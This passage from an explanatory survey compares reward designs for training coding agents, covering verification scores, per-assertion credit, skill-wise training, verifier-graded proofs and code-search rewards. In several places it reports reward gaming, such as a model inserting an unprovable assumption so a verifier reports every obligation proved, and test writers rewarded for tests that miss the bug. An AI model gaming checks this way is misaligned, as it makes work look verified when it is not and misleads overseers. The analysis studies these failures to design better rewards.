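The combined reward still ranks both correct patches above both wrong ones and separates the good tests from the poor ones. The last attempt gets no edit or process credit because a gate grants it only if the patch is correct or the verification score is positive. Without the gate, an agent could get up to 0.6 for editing a likely file and running a reproduction script, even if neither helped. When Mohsin and colleagues removed the gate, first-attempt success fell from 43.0% to 41.1%.

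With the combined reward, a correct attempt can get a negative advantage. If every attempt in a group is correct, those with weaker tests score below the average, and the update makes their correct patches less likely too. If every attempt is wrong, the one with the best test scores above the average, and the update makes its wrong patch more likely along with its test. A full-task reward would give no training signal in either case. The combined reward gives some useful signal about testing, but also a misleading one about repair.

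### Credit for each assertion

A second mechanism directs extra reinforcement to the assertions that did the work. The assertions that detect a wrong program share one unit of credit for it, which the grader can weight by the type of fault. Suppose that the four delivery-charge tests from the section on mutation scores are assertions in a single test, and that all faults have equal weight:

| Assertion | Mutants detected | Credit | Share of credit |
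|---|---|---|---|
| A: `shipping(80, True) == 0` | 4 | 0.5 | 10% |
| B: `shipping(20, False) == 5` | 5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| C: `shipping(50, False) == 0` | 1, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 50% |
| D: `shipping(49, False) == 5` | 3, 5 | 1.5 | 30% |

A and C split the credit for mutant 4, and B and D split it for mutant 5, so the order of the tests doesn't affect their rewards. The order does matter in *MIST-RL*, which rewards a test only for mutants that earlier tests missed.

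advantage of an assertion's tokens = attempt's advantage × (1 + β × assertion's share)

The constant β sets the size of the bonus, which applies only if the attempt's advantage is positive and either the patch is correct or the test detects every wrong program. The patch's tokens keep the ordinary advantage.

The grader has to run each assertion separately, because a Python test normally stops at the first one that fails. Longer assertions also get more total reinforcement, because every token receives the assertion's full share.

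### What the controls show

To measure what each part adds, Mohsin and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B from the same imitation-trained starting point, with the same issues, number of updates and rollout budget. The table gives results on the 270 held-out issues. Verifier precision is the share of correct patches among those that the agent's tests accept.

| Reinforcement learning | First-attempt success | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Verifier precision |
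|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 51.1% | 26.8% |
| Correctness only | 39.6% | 56.7% | 28.5% |
| With the verification score | 40.7% | 58.5% | 38.4% |
| With assertion credit as well | 43.0% | 60.7% | 41.7% |

Training on correctness alone produced 4.4 of the 7.8 points gained in first-attempt success. The narrow rewards added the other 3.4 points, or about nine issues, which is close to one standard error of a single rate. Both agents attempted the same issues, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But a gap of nine would be significant at the 5% level only if the agents had different outcomes on at most 17 issues, for example 13 that only the agent trained with the narrow rewards solved and four that only the other solved. Mohsin and colleagues specify three training seeds but give no error bars for these controls.

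The gain in verification is much better supported. Precision barely changed with correctness-only training but was 13.2 points higher with the full reward. The improvement also appears when all versions judge the same fixed collection of labelled patches:

| Reinforcement learning | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
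| Correctness only | 78.0% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| Full reward | 87.4% | 80.0% | 83.7% |

The full version rejected more wrong patches and also accepted more correct ones, so its tests hadn't simply become stricter. The median test went from no assertions before training to 11 after. Even a good verifier can have low precision when most patches are wrong. If only one patch in ten is correct, the rates in the last row give a precision of about 41%.

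Another experiment suggests the two gains have different causes. When Mohsin and colleagues removed the rounds in which the agent revises its test and patch after seeing the variants it missed, first-attempt success fell to 40.0%, almost the same as with correctness only, but precision was still 40.1%. The improvement in repair may therefore come mostly from this feedback, which includes variants written by Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. The improvement in verification seems to come from the reward itself.

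Assertion credit helped only when it went to the right assertions. Randomly shuffling the credit among assertions gave a precision of 31.5%, compared with 38.4% without any assertion credit. Spreading the credit evenly gave 38.0%.

Training can also favour verification too much. With a lower weight on correctness, precision rose from 41.7% to 43.2% while first-attempt success fell from 43.0% to 38.9%, slightly below the result of rewarding correctness alone. Mohsin and colleagues don't report the lower weight. If it was below 2.35, some wrong patches with good tests could have earned more than correct patches with poor ones.

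### Whether better verification leads to better repairs

Mohsin and colleagues tested this by pairing the patch-writing role of one model with the verifying role of another:

| Model writing the patch | Original model verifies | Trained model verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.9% | 36.5% |
| Trained | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The trained verifier added about 4.5 points whichever model wrote the patches. This is good evidence that verification helps repair, but the verifier was trained with both imitation and the full reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the narrow reward.

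A better verifier also helps when an agent makes several attempts and has to submit one. Reinforcement learning with the full reward raised the share of issues with at least one correct patch among eight attempts from 51.1% to 60.7%, and the share for which the agent chose a correct patch from 38.5% to 50.5%. If the agent had not become better at choosing, the second share would have risen only to about 45.7%, so better selection contributed about five of the 12 points.

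The improvement carried over to other projects and benchmarks:

| Test issues | First-attempt success after imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, projects used in training | 36.7% | 44.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, other projects | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| SWE-PolyBench | 24.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 15.7% | 20.2% |
| DeepSWE benchmark | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows are less independent than they look, because Mohsin and colleagues had studied failures on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks while developing the method. Verifier precision rose on all three other benchmarks, but only from 21.0% to 24.7% on SWE-bench Pro. These transfer results compare the agent before and after the whole reinforcement-learning stage. They don't include an agent trained on correctness alone, so they can't show whether gains from the narrow rewards carry over better than gains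 from a full-task reward would.

### Training skills before the full task

A trainer can also teach separate skills first and combine them later. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model in two roles, a bug fixer that writes patches and a test writer that writes tests to reproduce the reported bug. In both roles, the model follows a fixed procedure, finding the right file and then writing an edit, instead of choosing each step itself as an agent does.

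The model was first trained on about 150 billion tokens, built largely from GitHub issues and code changes, and then on DeepSeek R1's reasoning as both bug fixer and test writer. The last stage, reinforcement learning, covered only the editing step, with ten rollouts on each of 1,024 problems. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the hidden tests, and a test earned 1 if it met the fail-to-pass check. The bug fixer was therefore rewarded by the same standard as in the full task, but it didn't have to find the file to edit.

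Both success rates rose when the model trained in the two roles together, so neither skill prevented the other from improving. Measuring any interference more precisely would require a comparison with models given the same amount of training in only one role. Because of a known weakness in its check, the test writer sometimes earned a reward for a test that didn't properly cover the bug.

Within the fixed procedure, the model combined the two skills by writing up to 40 patches and 40 tests per issue and submitting the patch with the best test results. This raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 48.0% with one patch and one test to 60.4%. Even three patches and three tests did better than a majority vote among 40 patches.

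Yang and colleagues then turned the model into an agent by training it to imitate 5,016 recorded attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 48.6% of tasks at the first attempt. SWE-agent-LM-32B had reached 40.2% after imitating the same attempts, but it started from a smaller model, so we can't attribute the gap to the training in separate skills.

A better comparison gives the same agent training to four versions of the model, saved before and after each stage. After training on only 100 recorded attempts, the version with all three stages matched the original model trained on all 5,016. Most of that advantage seems to come from the earlier stages. With 200 attempts, the version previously trained only on the 150 billion tokens was already about as good, and the version saved just before reinforcement learning was similar to the final one in most settings.

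Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect on long attempts. After imitating all 5,016 attempts, the final version kept solving more tasks as the limit rose past 70 turns, while the version saved just before reinforcement learning levelled off at about 70 and the original model at about 50. But without any agent training, the final version did worse as an agent than the version before reinforcement learning, perhaps because it had become too used to the fixed procedure's input and output format. This suggests that narrow training can interfere with the full task, though a small amount of agent training removed the disadvantage.

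To see which skills carried over, Yang and colleagues checked each agent's patch when it first finished a fix, before it had rerun its tests, and again at the end. The table counts successes over three attempts at each of 500 tasks:

| Version before agent training | Correct when first finished | Added by later testing and revision | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 484 | 94 | 578 |
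| After all three stages | 605 | 113 | 718 |

In 121 of the 140 additional successes, the first complete fix already worked. The agent also got better at recovering from a wrong first fix, succeeding in about 13% of such cases instead of 9%. The later phase mixes test writing with reflection and further edits, and Yang and colleagues leave separate measurement of the test-writing skill to future work. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that repair skills transfer than that testing skills do. None of the four versions received reinforcement learning on whole agent attempts, so the experiment can't show whether training separate skills uses compute better than training on full tasks.

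*SoRFT* (2025), short for subtask-oriented reinforced fine-tuning, divides the work more finely by training a model to find the relevant file, function and lines and then write the edit, with rewards based on the reference fix. Mohsin and colleagues list a version with 7 billion parameters as solving 21.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Two of the other systems on the same base model scored higher and four scored lower, but the systems use different agent designs, so these scores don't show whether subtask rewards help.

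### Finer credit within one check

The full-task check itself can sometimes supply partial credit. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program verifier, a tool that tries to prove that code is correct for every input. The verifier needs a specification, a formal statement of what the program guarantees, and often proof annotations, such as facts that remain true each time a loop repeats. It splits the problem into separate statements to prove, called proof obligations, and accepts the program only if it proves them all.

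For the page-counting function, with at least zero items and a page size of at least one, the specification could contain two guarantees:

- result × size ≥ total, so every item has a page
- (result − 1) × size < total, so the last page isn't empty

A binary reward pays 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues instead use this score:

score = share of obligations proved + 2 for a complete, honest proof − 1 for changing the specification − 3 for assuming something that needed proof

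Their full version gives different weights to different kinds of obligation. With only the two guarantees above, some invented answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Guarantees proved | Binary reward | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(total + size - 1) // size` | both | 1 | 3 |
| `total // size` | second | 0 | 0.5 |
| `return 0` | second | 0 | 0.5 |
| `return 1` | neither | 0 | 0 |
| a wrong formula, with the violated guarantee deleted | not valid | 0 | at most 0 |
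| a wrong formula, with an instruction to assume the guarantees | not valid | 0 | at most −2 |

The graded score can rank the answers in a group even when all of them are wrong. The ranking isn't always useful, since `return 0` scores as much as `total // size`, a much more sensible attempt. The penalties are essential because the verifier accepts any assumption in the program without proof. On one task whose specification no program could satisfy, the model added such an assumption, and the verifier reported that every obligation was proved.

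Ma and colleagues compared the two rewards using the same environment, settings, number of training steps and episodes per step, which is close to the fair comparison described above. The table shows the share of held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the verification language Dafny, that a 35-billion-parameter model proved correct.

| Training | Writing only the proof annotations | Writing the code and the proof |
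|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded score | 76.7% | 93.5% |

When the model had to write both code and proof, using the graded score raised the result by 22.5 points. A second model, trained only to write annotations, helped in both of these runs, but it explains little of the gap because the model reached 88.7% with the graded score and no helper. The table shows each method's best checkpoint on the held-out programs, so all the results are somewhat optimistic.

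Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, where the binary reward provides no training signal. But the untrained model succeeded about equally often on both tasks, and the graded score made a large difference on only one, so average success rates can't explain the result. Failures may have been more concentrated on particular programs in one task, or partial proofs may have given more useful guidance when the model also wrote the code.

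A further experiment was closer to ordinary software repair. For issues from SWE-bench Verified, the model had to write a patch and also prove properties of a separate Python program that describes the required behaviour. With the helper model, the share of held-out issues resolved rose from 59.6% before reinforcement learning to 72.5% after it, but the experiment didn't compare the graded score with a binary one. The training also gave credit for each hidden test that the patch fixed, so the gain can't be attributed to the proof reward. Without the helper, the share rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no statistically clear upward trend during training. The proofs also don't directly verify the patch, because they concern the separate program.

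### Success on an isolated skill

Code search shows how much a skill can improve without a similar gain on the full task. Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScout*, trained models to name the files, modules and functions that need changing for an issue. The reward compares the answer with the places changed by the reference fix, using the F1 score at each of the three levels:

reward = F1 for files + F1 for modules + F1 for functions

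If the reference fix changes two functions and the agent names three, one of them correct, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 for functions is 0.4. The grader doesn't run code, so training is simple to set up. However, an agent that finds a different but equally good place for the fix gets no credit.

In early experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model often ran out of turns without answering, so Sutawika and colleagues added a reward of 1 for finishing on exactly the fourth and last turn. The bonus doesn't depend on the quality of the answer, so a useless answer on turn four earns as much as an earlier answer that lists the files perfectly but gets everything else wrong. Training compares rollouts within a group, so once every rollout in the group ends on the fourth turn, the bonus cancels out and only the quality of the answers separates them.

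The training greatly improved the skill. On SWE-bench Verified, the 14-billion-parameter model's average F1 rose from 43.1% to 68.6% for files and from 16.1% to 40.3% for functions. Sutawika and colleagues then gave the trained model's answers to two separate repair agents, and for comparison gave the same agents the locations from the reference fix:

| Locations given to the repair agent | Issues solved, 4-billion-parameter agent | Issues solved, 30-billion-parameter agent |
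|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 45.2% |
| From CodeScout | 17.2% | 46.0% |
| From the reference fix | 19.6% | 52.0% |

The weaker agent solved 19 more of the 500 issues with CodeScout's help, while the stronger one solved only four more, well within random error. The stronger agent needed slightly fewer steps, averaging 48 instead of 51. Even with the locations from the reference fix, it failed on 48% of issues, so better search alone can't solve most of the remaining issues. Results with those locations may also overstate the value of search, because a function's name can reveal which solution the developers chose.

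In *A2Agent*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026) reward the search in more detail. They noticed that agents often open the right code but leave it out of their answer, so the agent earns credit when it first sees a place that the reference fix changes, and more at the end for including the places it has seen in its answer. If it opens two of the right functions but names only one, it gets half of this final credit at the function level. To judge single steps, the trainer compares the results of different actions taken after the same recent search history.

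With a 4-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues' *A2Agent* reached an F1 of 72.6% for files and 38.6% for functions on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 68.5% and 36.8% for CodeScout's model of the same size. The agents differ in more than their rewards, since *A2Agent* first imitated a stronger model and has six search tools, while CodeScout's model learned by reinforcement learning alone and uses a terminal. A higher F1 also means only that an agent's answers match more closely the places that the developers edited. The results with the stronger repair agent suggest that a gain of two points for functions could leave the number of solved issues almost unchanged.
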